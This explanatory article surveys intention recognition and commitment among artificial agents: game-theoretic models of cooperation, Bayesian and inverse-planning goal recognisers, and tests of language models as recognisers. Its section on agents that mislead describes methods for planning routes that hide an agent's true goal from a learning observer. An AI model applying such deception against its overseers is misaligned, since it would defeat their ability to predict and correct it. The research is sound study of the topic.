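# Intention recognition and commitment among artificial agents

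## What are an intention and a commitment, and how is their evolution modelled?

An agent that shares a task or a resource with a person, a robot or another program often needs to know what the other will do before it can choose its own move. Intention recognition is the attempt to infer this from the other's behaviour. When the other agent makes a commitment, it limits its own options, which leaves less to infer. AI researchers have studied intention recognition since about 1980, while their ideas about commitment come largely from philosophy and economics. In the early 2010s, the computer scientists The Anh Han and Luís Moniz Pereira, then in Lisbon, began to study the two together using evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread through a population whose members copy whoever does well.

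Suppose two delivery robots from rival firms charge overnight from the same power line, and each picks a charging speed without seeing the other's choice. A robot that charges slowly makes one fewer delivery the next day but leaves its neighbour enough power to make two more. Whatever its neighbour does, a robot makes one more delivery by charging fast. Two robots that consider only their own firm's interest will therefore both charge fast, even though each would make one more delivery if both charged slowly.

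One robot could try to recognise the other's intention from its past behaviour. If they have shared the line for a month, it may have seen that its neighbour charges slowly as long as its partner does. Or it could propose a commitment before they plug in, under which both charge slowly and whichever breaks the deal pays the other firm. Han, Pereira and Santos, in *Intention Recognition, Commitment and the Evolution of Cooperation*, illustrate the choice with an apartment lease. Strangers sign one because assuming goodwill would be risky, but close friends may not bother, since they already know what to expect and a contract takes trouble to arrange. Intention recognition fails at a first meeting or when past behaviour has little bearing on the present case, and a commitment doesn't help if it is too much trouble to arrange or the penalty is too weak to matter.

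### Intention

In the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory (Bratman, 1987), an intention is part of a partial plan, which the agent fills in as the time to act approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes his definition of an intention as a pro-attitude that controls conduct and that "we are disposed to retain without reconsideration". A pro-attitude is any state that inclines an agent towards doing something. Desires are also pro-attitudes, but they don't settle what the agent will do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that someone can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing there is no time for both. Intending both would be irrational, because intentions have to fit together into one plan that the agent could carry out.

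In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for deciding in advance what to do: there may be little time to deliberate when the moment comes, and other people, as well as the agent's own later self, need something to plan around. An agent who keeps reopening the question loses both benefits, so Bratman makes resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention. His example is someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. Comparing the two again might now favour the concert, but doing so takes time and effort and can upset other plans that assumed the theatre. It may therefore be reasonable to go in without reconsidering, even though someone who did reconsider would reasonably have left.

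Not every philosopher accepts this. Donald Davidson likened an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given present beliefs, which gives the agent no general reason to stick to it once those beliefs change. Others suspect that Bratman's theory justifies a kind of rational irrationality, in which an agent has good reason to keep up a habit that sometimes leads it to act against its reasons. For an observer who only wants to predict behaviour, this dispute matters less than whether agents do stick to their plans, since recognising an intention is useful only if they do. People seem to. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng et al., 2023) reports four experiments in which participants navigated towards two equally desirable destinations and persisted with a goal in ways that a simulated agent driven by desire alone did not.

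*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gave the idea the exact form that artificial agents needed by analysing intention as a chosen goal plus the conditions under which the agent may drop it. A fanatical agent keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. A less rigid agent may also drop the goal when its reason for having it no longer holds. For example, a robot that intends to charge slowly because it expects its neighbour to do the same may change its plan once it learns that the neighbour won't. An intention is therefore a course of action that an agent has settled on and will keep to unless it has reason to reconsider. In repeated games, a player's intention is the decision rule it follows.

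### Commitment to someone else

Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, distinguishes psychological commitment, which binds an agent to its own plan, from social commitment, which binds it to another party. The commitment in Cohen and Levesque's title is psychological, while a lease is social. Singh describes a social commitment as a relation between a debtor, who owes an action, and a creditor, who is owed it. When a shipper promises a merchant to deliver a package to a customer, the shipper is the debtor and the merchant is the creditor; the customer only benefits. The debtor can cancel the commitment or delegate it to a new debtor, and the creditor can release the debtor from it. Social commitments are typically conditional, and a violation occurs when the condition comes true but the promised action never follows.

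Cohen and Levesque also sketched an account of commitments between agents, based on what each believes about the other's intentions. Singh argues against reducing commitments to beliefs and intentions. In his view, a social commitment can exist regardless of what either party believes or intends, and an outsider can check whether the debtor has complied without knowing the debtor's internal state. This suits robots built by rival firms. It also means that an agent can be committed to an action it never intended to perform, as is the case for a fake committer, an agent that accepts a deal and then defects.

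Drawing on the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the economist Thomas Schelling, iCog's *How can I credibly commit to others* defines making a commitment as an act that aims to influence another agent (the creditor) by changing her expectations, and that gives the committer an added motive to follow through. The motive can be money, reputation or feeling, and the game models represent it as a number. Committing in this sense means giving up options or attaching a penalty to them, so that others can expect a certain action.

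A signal is any observable act or message that changes what others believe about the sender's intention or commitment. *Intention Recognition, Commitment and Their Roles in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Han, 2012) distinguishes intended recognition, where the observed agent wants others to understand it and signals accordingly, from keyhole recognition, where the agent is unaware of its observer or indifferent to it. Agents can also signal to mislead, as Aesop's fox does when he praises the crow's singing to get the cheese out of her beak.

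Han and Pereira link intention recognition to commitment by treating a proposal to commit as a request for the other agent to express or clarify its intention. A robot that cannot predict what its neighbour will do from the neighbour's past actions can propose a deal, which also reveals the robot's own intention. A refusal is informative because an agent that already meant to cooperate would lose nothing by agreeing. Acceptance is harder to interpret because fake committers accept too, and how much it reveals depends on how much an agent would lose by breaking the deal.

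### The game

The charging problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which each player does better by defecting and both do worse if both defect. Its four payoffs have conventional letters:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. Much of the literature uses a simpler special case, the donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, with b > c. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The robots play a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

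A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. In the repeated version, each round leads to another with probability w, so a match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, and a player can base its behaviour on what has happened so far. Theorists add the condition 2R > T + S because otherwise two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

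Four decision rules recur in this work. Always cooperate (AllC) and always defect (AllD) ignore the other player. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS) also cooperates first, then repeats its own last move if it earned a good payoff (T or R) and switches otherwise.

TFT and WSLS respond differently to mistakes. Let α be the execution error, the probability that a player makes the opposite of the intended move. When two TFT players meet and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting until another mistake occurs. Two WSLS players recover in two rounds. The accidental defector did well and defects again, while its victim did badly and switches to defection. Both now earn P, so both switch back to cooperation. Against AllD, however, WSLS cooperates every second round and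 is exploited each time. Generous tit-for-tat, a forgiving variant of TFT, repairs mistakes by sometimes cooperating after a defection. *Reactive Strategies* (2014) writes such rules as pairs of numbers, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability after it defected. TFT is (1, 0), and generous tit-for-tat is (1, 1/3).

### How the models let strategies evolve

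Take a population of N players, each with a fixed strategy. Every player meets every other, and its average payoff is its fitness. If k players use strategy A and the rest use B, and π(A,B) is what an A-player earns against a B-player, then an A-player's fitness is

$$\Pi_A(k)=\frac{(k-1)\,\pi(A,A)+(N-k)\,\pi(A,B)}{N-1}$$

and a B-player's is the corresponding average over its own opponents. The best strategy can change as the mix changes, which is the main reason for modelling a population rather than a single pair.

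Now players imitate. At each step chance picks a player with fitness f_A and a model for it to copy with fitness f_B, and the player adopts the model's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

The parameter β sets the strength of selection. At β = 0, a player copies the model with probability 0.5, whatever their payoffs. If the model is ahead by one unit of payoff, the player copies it with probability 0.52 when β = 0.1 and more than 0.99 when β = 5. Players do not calculate a best reply, and they sometimes copy someone who is doing worse.

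Imitation alone eventually leaves everyone with the same strategy, and there it would stop. So the models add mutation: with a small probability a player switches to a strategy at random. If mutations are rare enough, each newcomer either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one arrives, and no more than two strategies are ever present together. The chance that a single A-player takes over a population of B-players is the fixation probability,

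$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\prod_{j=1}^{i}e^{-\beta[\Pi_A(j)-\Pi_B(j)]}}$$

When there are j A-players, the corresponding factor in the product is the odds that the next change removes one rather than adds one. If fitness makes no difference, ρ is 1/N, the benchmark for a neutral mutant.

The model then reduces to a small Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. In each state, everyone plays the same strategy. With q strategies, the probability of a jump from one state to another is the relevant fixation probability divided by q − 1, because the mutant is equally likely to play any of the other strategies. The stationary distribution is the share of time the chain spends in each state over the long run. Nearly every claim in the field that a strategy "wins" is based on this distribution.

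In a one-shot charging game with 100 robots, b = 2, c = 1, β = 0.1 and only AllC and AllD allowed, a defector's payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1), about 1.02, whatever the mix. A lone defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.097, almost ten times the neutral value. The probability that a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors is only about four in a million, so the population spends more than 99.99 per cent of its time in universal defection. In the models that follow, intention recognition and commitment have to reverse these odds to rescue cooperation.

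A stationary distribution describes a population over a very long time. It can show which strategies resist which invaders and how that changes with the payoffs, but a robot at the charger can't use it to predict what the machine beside it will do tonight. Evolved strategies are also more rigid than Bratman's intentions. Han (2022) acknowledges in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that players in these models change strategy only at the end of a generation, while Bratman's agents can reconsider or abandon an intention before the next round.

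### Which of two strategies has the edge

Often there is no need to compute the whole distribution. For two strategies it is enough to know whether A replaces B more easily than B replaces A, and in a large population it does when

$$\pi(A,A)+\pi(A,B)>\pi(B,A)+\pi(B,B)$$

Game theorists call such an A risk-dominant: it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to be playing A or B. In a population of N the exact condition is (N − 2)π(A,A) + Nπ(A,B) > Nπ(B,A) + (N − 2)π(B,B). (Han's thesis has the two weights on the right-hand side the other way round. That cannot be correct for N = 2, where no player ever meets its own kind, though the discrepancy disappears as N grows.)

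The same test can be applied to TFT and AllD over a match of r rounds without errors. Two TFT players each earn b − c per round. Against AllD, TFT loses c in the first round and nothing afterwards, averaging −c/r per round, while AllD gains b once, averaging b/r. Two AllD players earn nothing. TFT therefore has the advantage when r exceeds (b + c)/(b − c), which for the robots means more than three nights on the same power line. With ten nights and the same N and β as before, a population limited to these two rules spends about 97 per cent of its time playing TFT.

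The test compares only two strategies, and adding a third can change the outcome a great deal. When AllC is added to the ten-night game, TFT's share drops to about 61 per cent, with AllD at 33 and AllC at 6. AllC, which always cooperates, does TFT no direct harm. But the two earn exactly the same when only they are present, so AllC can replace TFT by chance, and defectors can then invade. *Reactive Strategies* reports a similar sensitivity in the replicator equation, which describes how strategies grow and decline in very large populations. Whether cooperation becomes established there depends on how many strategies are present at the start, and even on which version of the equation the modeller uses.

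## How can an agent infer a goal from the actions it sees?

To predict what one particular machine will do, an observer can start from what it has seen that machine do. Most methods for getting from actions to goals use Bayes' rule. If G is a candidate goal and O is the sequence of actions seen so far, then

$$P(G\mid O)\propto P(O\mid G)\times P(G)$$

The prior, P(G), is the probability of the goal before the agent acts. The likelihood, P(O|G), is the probability that an agent with that goal would take the observed actions. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal and rescales the results so they add up to one.

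Suppose a warehouse robot goes to the charger nine times as often as to the repair bay. It takes the east corridor on half of its trips to the charger and on all of its trips to the repair bay, and it has just turned into the east corridor. The turn makes the repair bay more likely than it was, but the charger is still the more likely goal. Multiplying the share of trips to each place by the share of those trips that use the east corridor gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the charger and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the repair bay, so the probability that the robot is going to the charger is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82 per cent.

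Many plan recognisers from the late 1970s and the 1980s only checked which goals were consistent with the observed actions. As Han notes, this leaves no way to choose between several consistent goals. Probabilistic methods can rank them. These methods differ mainly in how they estimate the likelihood of the actions given a goal. Some learn it from records of past behaviour, and others calculate what a sensible agent with that goal would do.

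### Learning from past behaviour

Han and Pereira's recogniser is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Theirs has three layers: causes influence intentions, and intentions influence actions. In Han's main example, an assistance system watches an elderly man who lives alone. He is looking around his living room for a book, a drink, the TV remote or the light switch. If the light is off, he must want the switch. If the light is on and the TV is off, the book has a probability of 0.71, the remote 0.50, the drink 0.49 and the switch 0.01. (These add up to more than one because he may want several things at once.)

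Then he opens the fridge. The system drops the light switch as too unlikely and adds food, which becomes the most likely goal with a probability of 0.63. But if the system also has the information that he ate half an hour ago and has had nothing to drink for hours, the drink becomes most likely at 0.77 and food falls to 0.21. The probabilities differ even though his two actions are the same, because the layer of causes supplies different priors.

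Experts write small fragments of the network, each linking one intention to one action or to its causes, and the program assembles them as it observes actions. Where several intentions can lead to the same action, the program assumes that each can cause it independently. For example, suppose wanting a book makes a man look around with probability 0.9, and wanting a drink does so with probability 0.7. If he wants both, he fails to look around only if neither intention prompts him to, so the probability that he looks around is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97. When two intentions exclude each other, for example because there is no time for both, the program merges them into one variable that can take only one value at a time.

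A change of mind is harder to detect, because everything the agent did before the change still counts as evidence for the old goal. The program can restore an intention it has dropped if a later action suggests it, but that takes time. An observer can detect a change earlier by looking at what might cause it. If a man who planned to go fishing hears a forecast of rain, the observer has reason to doubt the fishing trip before the man does anything. Han tested this on simulated game players that sometimes switched strategy halfway through. Precision rose by about 5 per cent when the recogniser was given information that a player had met a possible role model and how well that role model was doing, and by about 15 per cent when it was also given the role model's strategy.

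Human data came from the Linux plan corpus. For this collection, 56 students and staff at the University of Rochester carried out tasks such as finding a file with a given name, while a program recorded the commands they typed. The corpus has 547 sessions, with 19 goals and 43 different commands. An average session is six commands long, and the longest runs to 60. Each session has a single goal and no information about causes, so the network reduces to

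$$P(G\mid a_1,\dots,a_m)\propto P(G)\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(a_i\mid G)$$

where P(a|G) is the share of command a among all the commands that people typed while pursuing G. The formula ignores the order of the commands.

Han tested the recogniser on each session after training it on all the others. After each command, the recogniser predicted a goal if that goal's probability exceeded a threshold, and otherwise returned "don't know". With the threshold at 0.95, 78.6 per cent of its predictions were correct (its precision), but it predicted the correct goal on only 30.8 per cent of the occasions when it could have made a prediction (its recall). These figures imply that it returned "don't know" about 60 per cent of the time. When Han let it return the four most probable goals and lowered the threshold to 0.42, precision was 88.3 per cent and recall 61.2 per cent. Han chose the thresholds that scored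 best on these same sessions, as earlier studies of the corpus had done, so the figures slightly overstate the method's performance.

It makes sense for a recogniser to return "don't know" when the evidence is weak and a mistake would do a lot of harm. Someone who has only changed folder could be starting almost any of the 19 tasks. If acting on a correct guess gains g compared with waiting, and acting on a wrong one loses l, then acting is worthwhile only when the probability of the best guess exceeds l/(g + l). A threshold of 0.95 is therefore right when a wrong guess loses nineteen times as much as a correct one gains. However, Han found that as the threshold rose, precision peaked and then declined, which he attributed to the recogniser withholding guesses that would have been correct.

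### Working out what a sensible agent would do

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) lists two drawbacks of recognisers that rely on a library of known plans: the library can be tedious to write, and the agent may follow a plan that is not in it. A planning program avoids both problems because it can construct a plan for any goal from only a description of the available actions, including each one's requirements, effects and cost.

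Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), run such a program twice for each candidate goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the order in which they occurred, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. Let Δ be the cost of the second minus the cost of the first, or how much the agent would lose by acting differently. The likelihood is then

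$$P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\Delta}}$$

where κ > 0 sets how strongly the agent favours cheap plans. (Ramírez and Geffner subtract the other way round and write β for κ.) If every plan for the goal must include the observed actions, Δ is infinite and the likelihood is 1.

Suppose goals A and B have equal priors and κ = 1. For goal A, the lowest plan cost is 10 with the observed actions and 12 without them, so Δ = 2 and the likelihood is 0.88. For goal B, the costs are 14 and 10, so Δ = −4 and the likelihood is 0.018. The probability of goal A is then 0.88/(0.88 + 0.018), or about 98 per cent. But the observer has to assume a value for κ, and at κ = 0.25 the same costs give goal A a probability of only about 70 per cent.

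An earlier version of the method, from 2009, kept only those goals for which some optimal plan fitted the observations, so it failed as soon as the agent took an inefficient step. In Ramírez and Geffner's illustration, an agent wanders across an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six goals. Its path is not the start of a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method rules out all six, while the newer method ranks them and updates the ranking as the agent moves. After six steps, continuing along the observed path to goal A makes the route 3.17 units longer than one that avoids that path, while for goal C the difference is only 0.83. With κ = 1, that makes the path about seven and a half times as likely under C as under A. By step 11, only the agent's actual goal, E, remains likely.

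The formula compares the observed actions with the best alternative that avoids them, rather than with the best plan, because some actions fit a goal without being evidence for it. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes its first step upwards. That step lies on a shortest route to a goal straight ahead and also on one to a goal ahead and to the left. But the agent could have started towards the left-hand goal by going left without lengthening its route, whereas any other first step would have lengthened the route to the goal straight ahead. The upward step therefore favours the goal straight ahead.

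The method compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that does not. If a goal has four optimal plans and one of them fits the observations, the formula gives a likelihood of one half, although one quarter would be more natural. The method also needs a good planner, since an error in either plan's cost changes Δ. In one test, an agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the planner had up to 240 seconds per problem to improve its plans, the true word was always among the top-ranked candidates after 30 per cent of the agent's actions, with an average of three candidates sharing the top rank. With a faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the true word was among them only half the time, and even after every action it was missing in about a quarter of the cases.

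### Allowing for slips and bad plans

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, asked whether people infer goals in a similar way. In their model, an agent usually takes the step that gets it to its goal at the lowest cost. It sometimes takes a worse step, but less often when the extra cost is larger. Formally, the probability of each step is proportional to e raised to κ times its value, where the value is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal from there. Researchers call such an agent noisily rational.

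Suppose that at a fork, going left takes the agent one unit closer to A and one unit further from B, and going right does the reverse. A wrong turn then leaves the agent two units further from its goal than the correct turn would. With κ = 1, an agent heading for A goes left with probability 0.88, and one heading for B does so with probability 0.12. If the two goals were equally likely at the start, one left turn raises the probability of A to 88 per cent, and a second similar turn raises it to 98 per cent. With κ = 0.5, these probabilities are 73 and 88 per cent. An observer who assumes a higher κ, meaning a more careful agent, therefore becomes confident sooner, whether or not the agent is careful.

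In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models, and the table shows the correlations. In the second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and then judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point.

| Model of the agent | Judging as it moves | Judging afterwards |
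|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| May have a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model in the last row uses no planning, yet it comes close to the best model because the last step and the whole path point to the same goal in most of the mazes. In some mazes they differ, because the dot walked around a wall when it could have taken a short cut through a gap to goal B. Its next steps were equally good for A and B, and the last-step model rated the two about equally. People still considered A nearly twice as likely, since a dot heading for B would have used the gap. When the dot then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A. The changing-goal model fitted the first experiment best when the chance of a change was low but not zero.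 People seem to expect others to stick to their goals roughly as Bratman says intentions persist. However, the correlations measure the models' agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about the agent.

Besides making random slips, an agent may plan badly and then carry out the bad plan perfectly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, not realising that it should have collected two other keys first, and gets stuck. A person watching can see that it wanted the blue gem. But Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives that goal a likelihood of zero, because no successful plan for reaching the blue gem includes the fatal step.

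Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that looks ahead for a limited, random amount of time, heads for the most promising place it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer simulates many such agents, each with a goal and a partial plan. Whenever the real agent acts, the observer extends the simulated plans and gives more weight to the simulations that match. It discards poor matches but can bring their goals back later. Since the simulated agents plan only a little way ahead, the observer doesn't have to work out a complete solution for every goal. On many test problems, the method was accurate with far less computation than an earlier Bayesian method. The method also comes closer to recognising intentions in Bratman's sense, because each hypothesis includes the partial plan the agent is following.

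### Language models as recognisers

Large language models are another source of likelihoods, since their training text includes many descriptions of what people do and why. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on standard planning problems without any examples or extra training. Each prompt contained a formal description of the domain, a list of candidate goals (14.5 on average) and between 10 and 100 per cent of the agent's actions. The model had to score every goal. The researchers compared the models with a conventional program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The program ranks goals by the share of their landmarks that have already occurred.

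An answer counted as accurate if the recogniser ranked the true goal first, even if other goals tied with it. Because a recogniser could achieve this by ranking all goals equally, the researchers also reported precision, which divides the credit by the number of goals in first place.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Accuracy, all actions | Precision, 10% of actions | Precision, all actions |
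|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

When evidence is sparse, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, puts nearly five goals in first place on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program. This makes the model appear to beat the program. When all the actions are visible, the two perform about equally well. GPT-4o barely improved when given ten times as much evidence. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are plausible and failed to update on what the agent did.

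The models' explanations for their scores were unreliable. In one case GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal included a certain block, when several did. The models also did worse on goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal. All the models were overconfident when given only a few actions, which is when a recogniser should most often answer "don't know".

Some of the failures may come from the test itself. The prompt never mentioned that actions could be missing, so an incomplete sequence could look impossible. In one such case, GPT-OSS gave every goal the same score. The models also had to give their scores before their explanation. GPT-OSS generated between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4, so part of the performance gap between them could reflect how much each reasoned before answering, though the study doesn't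 test this.

The landmark program needed about three seconds per problem, while GPT-OSS took around two minutes on the researchers' own hardware. When a formal description of the situation already exists, there is little reason to prefer the language model. It should be more useful in situations that nobody has formalised, but these benchmarks include none. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) combines the two approaches by turning a description in ordinary language into a formal model, then using inverse planning to infer the goal.

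### Missing goals and false assumptions about the agent

Almost all of these methods need a list of candidate goals, and the probabilities of those goals add up to one even if the true goal isn't on the list. In the earlier example, goal A got 98 per cent with Δ = 2 against −4 for goal B. With values of −4 and −8, A would still have got 98 per cent, although the agent's actions would make little sense for either goal. Both likelihoods would be tiny, but after they are rescaled to add up to one, the probabilities don't show this. A recogniser should therefore check the likelihoods before relying on the ranking.

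The model in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) generates possible goals from the observed actions instead of choosing from a fixed list, then tests them by inverse planning. For example, when someone building a word from lettered blocks puts an i on top of an n, the model proposes "pink" and keeps or discards it as more blocks move. The set of possible goals is therefore open-ended, but the model can't infer a goal it never proposes.

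The assumption that agents behave near-rationally is harder to give up, because an observer cannot infer goals from actions unless the two are linked. Noise in the model accounts for occasional slips but not for systematic errors, as *NIPE* acknowledges of its own model of the agent. Baker and colleagues' model also assumes that the agent can see the whole maze. If a delivery robot's map lacks a short cut, the robot will take the long way round every time. An observer who thinks the robot knows the short cut will count each detour as evidence for some other destination, and will grow more confident with more observations without becoming more accurate.

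### Agents that mislead

So far we have assumed that the agent is indifferent to its observer. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) uses the term "obstructed recognition" for cases where the agent knows about the observer and tries to hinder it. Such an agent can run the recogniser's calculation in reverse to find actions that suggest the wrong goal or several goals at once. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats this as one of two related planning problems. In the other, a cooperative agent picks actions that make its goal obvious.

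Suppose a van is carrying cash across open country to one of two banks. Each bank is 10 km away, and they are 6 km apart. An observer calculates how much distance the van's route so far has added to the shortest trip to each bank. If the van drives straight towards the point halfway between the banks, the two figures stay equal until it gets there. It doesn't have to choose a bank until it has driven 9.5 km and is 3 km from each. The whole trip is 12.5 km instead of 10 km.

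Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, use Masters and Sardina's definition, under which a step is deceptive if the true goal is no more probable than some other goal. Every path has a last deceptive point, and within a certain distance of the goal deception is no longer worthwhile. For the van that distance is 3 km, because anywhere closer to its target bank is necessarily nearer to that bank than to the other. Deception therefore delays recognition but does not prevent it. Whether the delay matters depends on how early the observer has to act. A guard who needs to reach the right bank before the van does may learn its destination too late.

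While the van is on the halfway line, the likelihoods are equal, so the posterior is the same as the prior. A better model of the van's driving wouldn't change this. Only other information, such as the day of the week or where the van went on previous trips, can favor one bank over the other. An observer who meets the same agent repeatedly can also learn its habits, including how it tends to deceive.

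Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested how long an agent can keep deceiving an observer that learns. The observer, a neural network trained on honest routes, saw about half of the route on each trip and guessed which of five goals the agent was heading for. It was then shown the full route and the true goal. Liu and colleagues' method, which relies on a largely fixed pattern of ambiguous routes, worked well at first because the observer had never seen similar routes. Over 400 trips the advantage disappeared, and by the end the observer could identify the goal early in the route.

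An agent that adjusted its routes after every trip did not solve the problem, because the observer had always learned something new by the time the agent responded. Cao and colleagues' planner is designed to anticipate this learning. It also adjusts after every trip, but every second trip it revises the policy from which those adjustments start, taking into account how the observer's predictions have been changing. Throughout the 400 trips, it kept the probability that the observer assigned to the true goal lower than the other methods did, though its routes were slightly longer. In a version with pirates who used the observer's guesses to chase the agent, the pirates still caught it more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slower than with the other methods.

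This experiment gives both sides unusually good information. After every trip, the deceiver learns what the observer guessed, which few real deceivers could count on. The observer always learns where the agent went. Without that feedback, the observer could not have corrected its mistakes, and the fixed deceiver's routes might have kept fooling it.

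## How can an agent recognise a co-player's strategy from repeated play?

A robot that shares a power line with the same neighbour every night needs to know how the neighbour will respond tonight to what happened last night, not where the neighbour is heading. The robot therefore has to infer a decision rule, which takes the past rounds as input and gives the next move, or a probability for each move, as output. Bayes' rule applies as before, with strategies in place of goals. But the evidence now depends partly on the robot's own moves, because tit-for-tat looks different from unconditional cooperation only when someone defects against it.

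### Coding a match

Han codes each round of a match with two letters. The first letter is the result of the previous round for the observed player (R, S, T or P, as in the payoff table), or E for "empty" if there was no previous round. The second is the player's current move, C for cooperate or D for defect. SD therefore means that the player cooperated last time while the other defected, and that it now defects. Each of the four standard rules prescribes one move for each situation:

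| Rule | E (first round) | R (both cooperated) | S (only the other defected) | T (only the player defected) | P (both defected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | C | C | C | C | C |
| AllD | D | D | D | D | D |
| TFT | C | C | D | C | D |
| WSLS | C | C | D | D | C |

Without mistakes, AllC, TFT and WSLS all cooperate as long as no one defects, so a robot that always cooperates by charging slowly will never learn which of the three its neighbour is following. It has to defect at least once to distinguish AllC from the other two. TFT and WSLS both respond by defecting, and they differ only in what they do after they have defected themselves.

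In one of Han's examples, a TFT player produces the codes EC, RC, SD, PD and TD. The last move is a mistake, since the other player had just cooperated. Suppose an observer knows that 5 per cent of moves are mistakes and initially considers the four rules equally likely. A move has a likelihood of 0.95 under a rule that prescribes it and 0.05 under a rule that doesn't, so each mismatch makes a rule 19 times less likely relative to a rule that fits the move. After four rounds TFT has no mismatches, WSLS has one, and AllC and AllD have two each, which gives TFT a probability of 94.5 per cent. The mistaken fifth move fits WSLS but not TFT, so both rules now have one mismatch and a probability of about 49 per cent each.

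### A recogniser based on trust

The first recogniser that Han, Pereira and Santos published, in 2011, doesn't try to identify the rule. It only estimates whether the co-player is, on the whole, cooperative or defective towards the recogniser. It remembers the last M rounds. Let P be the number of times the recogniser itself cooperated in those rounds minus the number of times it defected, and let Q be the same difference for the co-player. (This P has nothing to do with the punishment payoff.)

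The prior comes from how the recogniser has treated the co-player. If it has mostly cooperated, the co-player probably trusts it, and the model sets the probability of trust at t = 1/2 + P/2M. A co-player that trusts the recogniser is cooperative with probability h, and one that doesn't is cooperative with probability 1 − h. Han calls h the recogniser's optimism and assumes that it is at least 0.5. With s = 2h − 1, the prior probability that the co-player is cooperative is

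$$p=ht+(1-h)(1-t)=\frac12+\frac{sP}{2M}$$

The likelihood comes from how the co-player has treated the recogniser. It is ℓ = 1/2 + Q/2M if the co-player is cooperative and 1 − ℓ if it is defective. The recogniser cooperates if "cooperative" is at least as probable as "defective", that is, if pℓ ≥ (1 − p)(1 − ℓ). Multiplying out the right-hand side reduces this to p + ℓ ≥ 1, or

$$sP+Q\ge 0$$

If h = 0.6 and the recogniser remembers four rounds, in which it cooperated once and the co-player cooperated three times, then P = −2 and Q = 2. The probability of trust is 0.25, so the prior is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.45. The likelihoods are 0.75 and 0.25, so the posterior probability that the co-player is cooperative is 0.3375/0.475, or about 0.71. The short rule gives the same decision because 0.2 × (−2) + 2 = 1.6, which is positive.

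The final rule is a weighted count of past moves and no longer contains probabilities. With h = 0.6, each of the recogniser's own moves counts a fifth as much as one of the co-player's. With a memory of two rounds, any h between 0.5 and 1 gives the same decisions. The recogniser cooperates if the co-player cooperated twice and defects if the co-player defected twice. If the co-player cooperated once and defected once, the recogniser cooperates unless it defected both times itself. Han describes the method as a heuristic that generalises tit-for-tat.

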